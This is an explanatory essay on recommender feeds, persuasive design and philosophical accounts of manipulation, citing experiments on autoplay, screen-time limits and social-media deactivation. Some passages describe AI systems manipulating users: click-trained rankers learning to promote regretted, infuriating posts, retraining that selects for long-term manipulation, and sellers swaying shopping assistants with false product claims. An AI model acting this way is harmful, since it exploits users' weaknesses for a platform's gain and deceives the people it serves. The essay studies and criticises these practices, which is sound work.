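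A seller who gives an assistant a false sales figure exploits the user, who bears the loss when the assistant believes the figure and takes the shortcut. Similarly, a supplier who shows a company's buyer a forged safety certificate wrongs the company, even if nobody else there ever sees the certificate.

Whether the assistant's maker also exploits the user depends partly on whether it gains from the sale. If it earns nothing, it is like a shop fooled by fake reviews. If it takes a commission, it earns money when users follow bad recommendations, and so profits from their own shortcut of trusting an adviser that is usually right. According to Chu and Hou, OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026 and says it generates the answers independently of the ads. Sellers can still try to influence the answers through their product descriptions.

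Delegating shopping to an assistant also removes a safeguard. A shopper who sees "10,000 sold" can doubt it, but one who sees only the assistant's choice doesn't know that the claim influenced it. Human shoppers vary in what they fall for, whereas a phrase that sways one model may affect all its users at once. However, the model's maker can add a warning or retrain it for everyone, which nobody can do for human shoppers.

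### What changes from the shop shelf

Sellers can reply that shops have always arranged their shelves. Supermarkets put profitable brands at eye level, and a restaurant may list one very expensive wine to make the others look reasonable. This is a good reply to the claim that arranging options is wrong in itself, because every list needs an order and some products will look better beside others whatever the shop intends.

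A physical shelf is the same for everyone, so a shop can't arrange it differently for each customer. The joke experiment found that people differ greatly in how far a displayed rating moves them. An online shop that recorded each customer's responses could show inflated ratings only to the people they influence. This would be hard to detect, because visitors to a website can't see the pages it shows to others, whereas a rival or an inspector can walk into a supermarket and see what its customers see. None of these experiments shows a shop doing this, although the data needed for personalisation would make it possible.

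Constant testing can also find effective decoys by accident. A shopkeeper has to think of a decoy, and the savings-account results suggest that many would fail. A website can try thousands of arrangements and keep the ones that sell, without anyone noticing that a successful one contains a decoy. The greedy strategy in the Mirror simulation gained clicks in a similar way, by placing a middling item before the best one.

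The same techniques could also protect shoppers. Teppan and Felfernig were working on a filter that would detect decoys in a set of recommendations and identify which items to add or remove to make the comparison fairer. A shop that used the filter would give up any extra profit from its decoys.

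## Endless feeds, impulsive viewing and self-control

A feed that shows advertisements earns more the longer people stay. The mental shortcut most relevant to such a feed is the preference for immediate reward. Watching one more thirty-second video at midnight seems reasonable each time, but someone who does it eighty times loses forty minutes of sleep.

### How a feed keeps people watching

People tend to move on to something else when they reach the end of a newspaper or a television programme. Autoplay removes that stopping point by starting the next video unless the viewer intervenes. On Netflix, the next episode begins after five seconds, according to *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). Autoplay is on by default, and subscribers can turn it off only in a web browser, although most people in the study usually watched on a television. Endless scrolling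 similarly loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. With either feature, people can continue with little or no thought until they decide to stop.

Unpredictable rewards give people a reason to continue even when the current item is dull. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked steadily at a key that released food after a varying number of pecks, and kept pecking long after the food stopped. A feed is similarly unpredictable, since the next swipe may bring a wonderful video or a tedious one. This is true of any feed of uneven quality, even if nobody designed it to be unpredictable. The effect is therefore hard to test, because researchers can't easily make every post equally good, whereas they can switch off a feature like autoplay.

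Personalised selection strengthens the other features, since few people would sit through a long string of random videos. It can also create a rabbit hole, a run of increasingly similar recommendations based on what the user has already watched. Suppose one in ten videos in a user's feed is about dieting, and the user finishes 80 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the others. If each topic's share of tomorrow's feed equals its share of the videos finished today, dieting goes from 10 per cent of the feed to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 per cent in four days, even though the user's taste hasn't changed. In real systems, a topic's share grows more slowly because the systems limit repetition and try out other topics.

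The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. A later section discusses this case together with the American trials.

### Heavy use, regretted use and addiction

Heavy use differs from regretted use, which is time that a person would, on reflection, rather have spent differently. Someone who watches videos for five hours a day may be recovering from an operation and glad of the company. Regretted use may amount to only twenty minutes. Brown describes this kind of conflict using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want.

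*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), uses "addiction" in a broader sense than the clinical one. It means that using a product today makes people want it more tomorrow, and that people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. The brief explains that the DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people persist despite harmful consequences and struggle to control what they do. The manual does not list social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

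In a survey of 1,933 American adults, 84 per cent often or always showed at least one sign of what the researchers class as moderate addiction. But one of those signs is checking the phone on waking, which over 70 per cent did. Wanting to use the phone less is a better measure of regret. About 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while 42 per cent wanted no change. Most said their phone made their life better, and 19 per cent said it made it worse.

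### Two selves sharing one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically the same mistake in a feed as in the imagined pantry that kept ordering Doritos. In the model, each user consists of two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If not, the deliberating self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app.

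In the simplest case, the deliberating self stops the session whenever it gets the chance. Each item then leads to the next with probability p, and a session averages 1/(1 − p) items. Suppose p is 0.8 and each item is worth 0.2 more to the user than what they would otherwise have done with the time. The average session is five items long, and the user gains 1. A redesign then raises p to 0.9, but each item is now worth 0.1 less than the alternative. The average session doubles to ten items, and the user loses 1. A company that judged the redesign by viewing time would call it a success.

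The full model allows for users who want more than one item. After each item, the deliberating self still wants another with probability q. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. An item is worth v on average while the interest lasts and nothing afterwards.

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they watched because they failed to stop. The table gives four invented cases, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

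| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 4/5, p = 1/2) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder to put down (p = 2/3) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 5/6) | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Much harder to put down (p = 3/4) | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from six items to seven, but one makes the user worse off and the other better off. A company that sees only average session length can't tell them apart, even if it wants its users to be happy.

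With the fourth feed, a user who foresees the loss will not open the app at all. So as a feed becomes harder to put down, sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. Since a user who foresees a loss stays away, the ten-item session in the simpler example can recur only if the user keeps misjudging what a visit will be like.

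In the model, videos that are hard to put down may also be better videos. Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case in which users benefit as a feed becomes more gripping, up to a point. They also show that long sessions can be a bad sign even when users are not acting on impulse, as when a series of tutorials takes an hour to teach what one short video could. Engagement is a good guide to users' interests if nothing in the feed is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable.

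In the model, autoplay raises p and a suggested break lowers it. The size of both effects depends on the material. The researchers compare this to a host who keeps refilling a bowl at a party, which matters more if the bowl holds crisps than salad. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably staying because nothing had interrupted them.

### The screen-time experiment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the research paper behind the policy brief, used an experiment to estimate how much viewing people would not want on reflection. The *American Economic Review* published it in 2022. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. All participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

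To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Cutting down for a while made it easier to keep use down after the payments ended. The group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

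To test for self-control problems, they let another random group set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and users usually couldn't override it immediately, whereas the tools built into Apple and Android phones allow this. Though nobody paid them to, 78 per cent of the group set limits that actually constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. This suggests a self-control problem, because someone who is happy with how much they use Instagram has no reason to lock themselves out of it. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

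They were only partly aware of the problem. People in the comparison group repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even after a reminder of how much they had used the apps recently. Such users could keep returning to a feed that makes them slightly worse off, though a 4 per cent error is too small to keep them using a feed for long if it makes them much worse off.

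Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The measured effect of the limits was smaller, at 22 minutes or 16 per cent. The estimate is higher because overuse today also strengthens the habit of use later, and the economists used a model to project that effect into the long run. It therefore depends on assumptions, such as how quickly a habit fades. Some of these are cautious. For example, the calculation assumes that the limits removed the self-control problem entirely, and if they removed only part of it, the true share is larger.

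The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had raised screen time, and the surveys walked people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. The effect also varied widely in the model, where self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

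None of this isolates the recommender's effect, because the total includes reading friends' messages and browsing the web, which people may also find hard to stop. It also does not show that people would be better off without social media. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, and that the value people get from a single large platform is between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

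### Switching off autoplay and slowing people down

Experiments that change one feature come closer to showing that feature's effect. In the Netflix study, 38 regular viewers turned autoplay off and another 38 left it on, for between 10 and 17 days in the summer of 2023. The researchers compared everyone's viewing records with those for the previous six months. Without autoplay, people watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between one programme and the next grew by only about 24 seconds, so the reduction came mostly from people stopping sooner.

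The sample was small, people knew which group they were in, and many shared their accounts. The result is still hard to explain if autoplay only saves viewers from pressing a button. But participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having, and most had felt in control of their viewing beforehand. The extra 21 minutes may be worthwhile for those who like autoplay.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) tested small obstacles that appear when people open an app. It observed 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who spent an average of 3 hours 19 minutes a day on social media, for two weeks before introducing the obstacles and four weeks afterwards. One group had to wait six seconds each time they opened an app, and their use fell by 36 per cent. Another group had to say how long they planned to stay and got a reminder if they overran, and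 their use fell by 31 per cent. A third group was asked at every fifth opening why they were there. Their use barely changed, so seasonal changes are unlikely to explain the other groups' declines.

Teenagers who had to wait six seconds at the start of a session opened the apps 59 per cent less often, but their average session became 40 per cent longer. They may have dropped the quick checks and kept the long sessions. The wait did not help them stop once they had started. The planning prompt, which included a reminder during the session, reduced use by 36 per cent among teenagers with low self-control and by 25 per cent among those with high self-control. Satisfaction with social media did not change in any group, which suggests that the teenagers had not valued the lost hours much.

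In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of interrupting 104 people as they scrolled through short videos. After 15 minutes, the phone showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually made the picture harder to see, or vibrated more and more strongly. The pop-up got people to stop soonest, but those who ignored it quickly came to resent it. People tolerated the fading picture for longer. Highly impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, while the type of interruption made little difference to people with low impulsivity. Every participant was interrupted in some way, so the study compares the three methods but does not measure how much scrolling they prevented.

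Removing endless scrolling is a stronger step. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which people reported 21 per cent less distraction after the researchers disabled endless scrolling and similar features. In another study they cite, users had to interact with each post before moving on. These users paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating.

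### The dispute over mental health

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on leaving social media. According to Northeastern University, the experiment recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users. Before the 2020 American election, some left their platform for six weeks and others for only the first of those weeks. Those who stayed away longer scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to just above the 52nd.

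People who doubt that social media does much damage can point to how small this effect is, and to studies that found no clear effect on wellbeing. In the screen-time experiment, paying people to cut down improved their concentration but had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The Danish teenagers gave up about a third of their use and reported no change in wellbeing, though a study of 269 people could easily miss an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. That figure is based on correlations and combines very different uses of technology.

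Critics reply that such trials do not test their claim about what happened when nearly all American teenagers joined social media. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that when a trial assigns one teenager to quit, her friends stay online. If parties and friendships have moved onto an app, a girl who quits by herself does not get them back, and she may also miss what her friends arrange there.

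The best evidence for the critics therefore comes from studies of whole communities. Facebook opened to American colleges gradually from 2004, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that already had it with colleges still waiting. They found that students' mental health got worse when Facebook arrived. This comes much closer to testing mass adoption, but Facebook then had no short videos and, at first, no news feed. The 2026 brief also cites work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that social media appears to benefit its users until one counts the harm to people who are not on it. Someone may wish that a platform did not exist, and stay on it only because everyone else is there.

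Adults who quit alone for a few weeks benefit slightly on average. As Felton argues, the trials leave the larger claim about a generation of teenagers mostly untested, but that is not evidence that the claim is true.

Regret is a separate finding from harm to mental health. Someone can regret an evening of scrolling without becoming more anxious or depressed, and a teenager can sleep badly because of late-night scrolling without regretting it. Whether a feed exploits users depends on the standards they hold on reflection, so it could exploit them even if it had no effect on depression. Evidence of harm would not establish exploitation either, because some of the harm might come from bullying or from seeing friends' holidays, which can also hurt people in a feed that shows the newest posts first.

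### Users with particular vulnerabilities

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. An average improvement of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that everyone who left Instagram felt slightly better, or that one person in 25 improved by one standard deviation and the rest did not change. In exploratory results, women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect and people over 35 for most of the Facebook effect, which suggests the effects may have been somewhat uneven.

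For people with eating disorders, what they watch may matter more than how long they watch. In *Vulnerable by Design*, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues note that dieting videos may do most viewers no harm but could hurt someone with an eating disorder who sees many of them. This can happen even if the recommender has no data about the illness, because someone preoccupied with food will linger on the videos and the feed will fill up with them.

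Nyhan and colleagues argue that laws and policies are wrong to define vulnerability by traits such as age or disability, because a system's design can make anyone vulnerable. They offer no data of their own, and some of the studies they cite are correlational. One links teenage girls' dissatisfaction with their bodies to the time they spent comparing themselves with others online, but girls who already disliked their bodies may have made more comparisons. Still, the argument fits how recommenders work, since a person's viewing can reveal a weakness that isn't on any list of protected traits and may be temporary, such as grief or a recent relapse.

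A daily time limit would do little for someone with an eating disorder if they spend most of the twenty minutes they allow themselves on dieting videos. A control that removed the topic would suit them better, if it worked and they wanted to use it. They may not want to, because the illness can shape what a person endorses on reflection as well as what they do on impulse. A patient might consider the matter carefully and still ask for more of the videos, and the system could not then detect the problem from viewing time or survey answers.

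## When exploiting a shortcut is manipulation

Calling a feed manipulative is a stronger charge than saying it exploits a shortcut. Exploitation depends on results: a cue misleads the user, the system's objective rises and the user ends up worse off. Manipulation concerns how one party gets another to act, and the word usually implies blame. Philosophers generally distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else makes an influence manipulative, so whether a feed counts as manipulative can depend on which account is used.

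### Coercion, deception, trading and nudging

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, separate four ways in which a recommender can steer people. They start from a standard model of choice, in which a person picks the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | action) × value of the outcome

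Suppose a video is worth 5 to a viewer if a certain film star appears in it and −1 if not, while closing the app is worth 0. If the viewer knows the star has a 10 per cent chance of appearing, the expected value of watching is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the viewer closes the app.

Deception distorts the viewer's estimates. A thumbnail of the star might convince the viewer that the star has an 80 per cent chance of appearing, so that watching seems worth 3.8. Coercion takes options away, as when an advertisement has no skip button. In trading, the system finds a video in which the star really does have that chance of appearing, and both sides gain. Nudging steers the choice by changing how options appear, without removing any or changing their prices much. With autoplay, for example, the viewer could still work out that the next video isn't worth watching, but it starts before they do.

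Burr and colleagues note that a nudge can leave people better or worse off, which is why most of the argument is about nudging. Defenders of nudging point out that somebody has to put the options in some order, and any order will favour something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. This reply works against anyone who chooses an order for its hidden effect, but it has less bearing on an order that nobody chose for that purpose, which is usually the case with a trained ranking model.

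### Rival definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberate, covert influence on people's decisions that works by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. On this view, a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it openly helps shoppers think, but putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it is meant to work without diners noticing.

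Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that people can manipulate us openly. In one of his examples, Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours provocative posts. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away more resentful of the left. Susser and colleagues would say that such influence is at most a failed attempt at manipulation, since people who know about an influence can take it into account. Klenk thinks this makes whether someone has manipulated depend too much on the victim, because a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's vanity does the same thing whether or not the buyer sees through it.

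Other accounts define manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason. Taken literally, bypassing covers little beyond imaginary cases such as subliminal advertising that works, but if it means any influence other than rational argument, it includes dressing smartly for a first date. More careful versions define manipulation as interfering with a person's ability to respond to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo includes cases where people do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

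Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also be faulty, when someone dwells on something that matters little to their choice, as much clickbait leads people to do. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that the manipulator's own standards determine what counts as faulty, so someone who spreads a groundless panic but sincerely believes it is warranted is not manipulating anyone.

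Nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for this account, because someone who gives in to them may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. The broader account would include a feed that keeps someone watching at midnight when they know they should stop.

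Klenk's definition has two conditions. The manipulator uses a certain method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons for it. A parent who wants a child to wear a coat, and picks whichever trick works, meets both conditions even if the child has an excellent reason to wear one. Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan carefully.

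Under Klenk's definition, a lot of ordinary selling is manipulative. He accepts this because he uses the word neutrally and treats whether a given manipulation is wrong as a separate question. Showing that a feed is manipulative in his sense is therefore a much weaker criticism of it.

### Four tests for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how these ideas apply to a system that may manipulate people without its designers intending it. They don't settle on a definition, but they identify four things to test for.

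The first is incentive, meaning whether influencing people would earn the system more reward in training. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through the user's state of mind, to the system's reward. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since a poorly trained system may never learn to act on it.

They say a system has intent only if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They add this test to exclude accidents. A system that tries actions at random will sometimes do something covert and harmful, but not in pursuit of any goal.

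Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can't measure it just by asking, because asking people whether the feed changed their mood may itself lead them to say yes. Few people understand how a recommender works, so many recommenders may count as covert without concealing anything.

An influence harms a person if they would have been better off without it. To apply this test, somebody has to decide what would have happened without the influence and which changes in a person are bad. The simulations of preference shifts had the same problem with their baseline of "natural" tastes.

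### The same four cases under each account

Here are four cases. A bookshop displays true sales figures beside each novel. A feed trained on clicks has learned to promote infuriating posts that its users regret reading, and nobody at the company intended this or knows about it. A platform labels a post "This headline is clickbait", but readers click anyway, learn nothing and regret clicking. A fitness app's user wants to run more but keeps putting it off. Without telling her, the app moves friends' posts about running up her feed on evenings when she usually stays in. She runs more and is glad.

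| Account | Honest sales figures | Unintended exploitation | Labelled clickbait | Hidden push to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Subverting reason | No | Only if intent is unnecessary | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty mental states or mistakes (Noggle) | No | No | Yes | Depends how it works |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends why the shop shows them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
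| All four of Carroll and colleagues' tests | No | Only if the system plans | No | Only if lost autonomy is a harm |
| *Exploitation, for comparison* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |

*Whether each case counts as manipulation. The last row applies the definition of exploitation instead.*

The sales figures are the easiest to defend. They are in plain view and give readers some evidence of quality, although Susser and colleagues list cues about what others have chosen among a manipulator's tools. Only the indifference account raises a doubt. It implies that the shop is manipulating readers, even with accurate figures, if it would show the figures whether or not they were informative. Two shops with identical pages could therefore be judged differently, which seems odd. But the difference would show if fake orders later corrupted the figures, because a shop that cared about informing its customers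 would take them down.

Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether exploiting a shortcut unintentionally counts. Most definitions require intention. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as one in which the manipulator intentionally influences people's attitudes. The philosopher Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", with no mention of intention.

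The label on the clickbait makes its influence open, so the post isn't manipulative on the hidden-influence account. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence and accept it have been persuaded, while those who know and don't accept it have been coerced. Neither description fits someone who reads the label, decides the post is worthless and clicks anyway, because nobody gave that reader a reason or took away an option. Noggle's later account fits the case better, because the headline works by tempting readers to act against their own judgement.

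In the exercise case, the user gets what she wants, and even what she wants to want, but doesn't know how she came to get it. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation because the harm lies in how she came to decide, whatever the result. On Noggle's account, the app manipulates her if its posts lead her into a mistake, such as believing that all her friends run every evening. If they only bring running to mind as much as it deserves, she has made no mistake. On the indifference account, the app manipulates her if its makers chose the method simply because it works.

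The last row of the table matches none of the others, so exploitation and manipulation are separate objections. On most accounts, a company can exploit people without manipulating them, and it can also manipulate them in ways that benefit them.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Carroll and colleagues discuss several ways to detect a system's intent from the outside, without claiming that it has a mind. One is to ask whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If infuriating posts began to drive users away, a ranking model that only predicts clicks would keep showing them until engineers retrained it on new data. The model alone hardly seems to be planning anything, but the model combined with the company's routine retraining does adapt. Carroll and colleagues also note that even if each model is optimised only for tomorrow's clicks,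 a company that keeps whichever version earns most can end up selecting for long-term manipulation.

In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, Klenk suggests asking whether an influence is accidental instead of whether anyone intended it. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching because it optimises for that, so the effect is not accidental. On this view, the system can manipulate people much as some orchids deceive bees. These orchids resemble female bees because the resemblance gets them pollinated, though nobody thinks the orchids are to blame.

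Some evidence suggests that real systems have learned to do this. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have had to add explicit rules to rank clickbait and angry posts lower, which suggests that their systems had been promoting such posts. They acknowledge that creators and audiences may explain at least part of the spread.

Only a person or an organisation can be blamed, and the obvious candidate is the company. Suppose a new ranking raises viewing time by 3 per cent, and the company's researchers trace the gain to videos that people regret watching. Before this finding, the company meant only to raise viewing time. If it keeps the ranking afterwards, it is knowingly using a misleading method.

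If people stopped making the mistake, the company's extra viewing time would disappear. The company could reply that it foresees the regret without aiming at it, as a dentist foresees pain, but a dentist doesn't depend on the pain and could do the same work if the patient felt nothing. Once the company knows that it depends on the mistake and says nothing to users, there is a good case against it even on accounts of manipulation that require intention.

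The closest public example is from Facebook, which chose a milder penalty for the kind of post that users had called "bad for the world" after a stronger penalty led people to open the app less often. The match is imperfect because a post can be bad for the world without its readers regretting it.

A company might prefer not to find out whether its system manipulates users. Carroll and colleagues observe that publishing proof of manipulation would probably hurt the company, and outsiders rarely have the access needed to produce it. But ignorance is a weak defence. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation requires only having an aim and being reckless about how to achieve it. Carroll and colleagues also hold designers responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they didn't foresee. This responsibility doesn't settle what the law should require of designers, including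 whether it should ban manipulative design.

### The charge, premise by premise

The moral case against feeds can be set out in four premises:

1. The feed influences people's choices through cues, not reasons.
2. People cannot readily notice this.
3. The influence serves the platform at their expense.
4. Influence of that kind wrongs a person.

If all four are true, the feed wrongs its users.

One objection to the first premise is that a cue is often a reason. Someone who picks a much-downloaded song because others liked it is responding to evidence, and Gigerenzer's work suggests that this can be a sensible way to choose. The reply is that a ranking trained on clicks promotes misleading cues as readily as informative ones. This defends the premise only for misleading cues, so the charge of manipulation can't cover everything in a feed.

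Susser and colleagues would defend the second premise even if everyone now knows that feeds try to hold their attention, because that knowledge is too general to help. To resist an influence, people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. People also stop noticing a familiar app and see only what it shows them. Someone may know that feeds favour anger without realising that they were shown five angry posts this evening because they lingered on one yesterday.

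Mondragón Briseño (2024), in *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, simulated readers using a book recommender. Their preferences shifted by 2.58 per cent when the system favoured no books, by 9.79 per cent when it secretly favoured some, and by 4.01 per cent when readers knew about the favouring. Awareness therefore removed about four fifths of the shift that the favouring added. This result depends on how the model makes informed readers behave. If real people are more like Marianne, the second premise matters less, because an influence that they notice can still work on them. Critics could then drop the premise and rely on Noggle's or Klenk's account.

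One objection to the third premise is that most recommendations benefit both the platform and its users, who find songs and articles they would otherwise have missed. But just as serving good food doesn't entitle a restaurant to pad the bill, the benefits of other recommendations don't entitle a platform to profit from a user's mistake.

This premise nonetheless has the largest gap in its evidence. The Twitter audit didn't trace the company's gain to the political tweets that people didn't want, and the screen-time experiment didn't isolate the recommender's effect. The premise probably holds for some posts and users but is unlikely to hold for a whole feed.

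Cohen (2025) opposes the fourth premise most directly, arguing that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so. People constantly use it to make social life easier, for example by putting a nervous guest at ease without the guest noticing. But the premise covers only influence that is hard to notice and that harms people for someone else's benefit, and putting a guest at ease doesn't harm the guest.

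It is harder to say whether the hidden method is part of the wrong or only the loss matters. Susser and colleagues think the method is the deeper problem because it violates autonomy, meaning people's capacity to make their own decisions for reasons they endorse. Klenk and Hancock disagree in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, arguing that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it by experiment.

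The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports part of each view. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy and is probably right to do it. Yet an honest way of helping her would have been better. If so, manipulation counts against an action even when it protects a person's own choice, though other considerations can outweigh it.

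The fitness app's behavior is harder to excuse than the friend's, because an honest alternative is available. Burr and colleagues describe a tracker that reminds people when the bedtime they committed to is approaching. The fitness app could similarly ask its user whether she would like to see her friends' runs on the evenings when she tends to stay in.

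## Whose preferences a recommender should serve: the impulsive user or the reflective one

Designers who ask the fitness app's user what she wants assume that her answer is a better guide than her behaviour. She says she would like to run more, but most evenings she stays in. In economics, a revealed preference is one inferred from a person's choices, and a stated preference is one the person reports when asked. A reflective preference is what someone wants after thinking it over, including which of their impulses they want to act on. Her answer is evidence of her reflective preference, though she may also give it because running sounds admirable.

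Most recommenders follow revealed preferences, because they record what users click and how long they view it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that these signals over-represent quick, emotional reactions, especially when people make many choices in a short time. The philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, complain that researchers usually justify recommenders by saying they satisfy users' preferences, but have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

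### Two orders of desire

Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wishing not to want one. On his view, people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. An addict who hates his addiction gets the drug he craves, but he is moved by a desire he does not want to be moved by.

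Brown builds the autonomy objection on this distinction. Part of living authentically is acting on desires that one endorses. Recommenders choose what to show based on what people do, which doesn't reveal which of their desires they endorse. So a recommender will feed desires that its users wish they didn't have, even if its code has no faults.

Brown's argument depends mostly on the step from behaviour to endorsement, which Brown takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen argued in the 1970s that choices alone cannot show what a person prefers. Someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned treat or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought that finding out also requires "introspection and discussion".

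The same point applies to feeds, which record Brown's twelve seconds on a video the same way whether the viewer liked it, hated it or was listening to a spouse. A system that responds with more videos like it is right only if the viewer liked it.

An engineer could reply that no system relies on a single view. Over a thousand videos, the spouse's interruptions will fall on good and bad ones alike and cancel out, and hate-watching may leave traces such as angry replies. But, as with the smart pantry, a longer record won't show whether someone who watches celebrity gossip every night wishes she didn't.

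Some behaviour does express a reflective wish. People who set a screen-time limit they can't easily override, or unfollow an account they always click on, are acting on a second-order desire. Brown's argument is strongest against signals like viewing time, which he says barely count as decisions.

### The defence of clicks

The case for revealed preference starts from the gap between what people say and what they do. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal. They also say they want independent bookshops in the town centre, but buy their books online. Stafford thinks trusting the behaviour is partly right.

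*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the dispute as a fictional board meeting at a company whose product guides its users' entire lives. Randy, a libertarian, defends the existing system. He argues that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm was right to show them, and that if people tire of the videos, they will stop watching and the algorithm will learn from that. A colleague wants to replace the cat videos with poetry for users who wish they read more of it. Randy refuses because he thinks people are entitled to fall short of their ideals and nobody in the room has the right to decide which of a user's conflicting desires should take priority.

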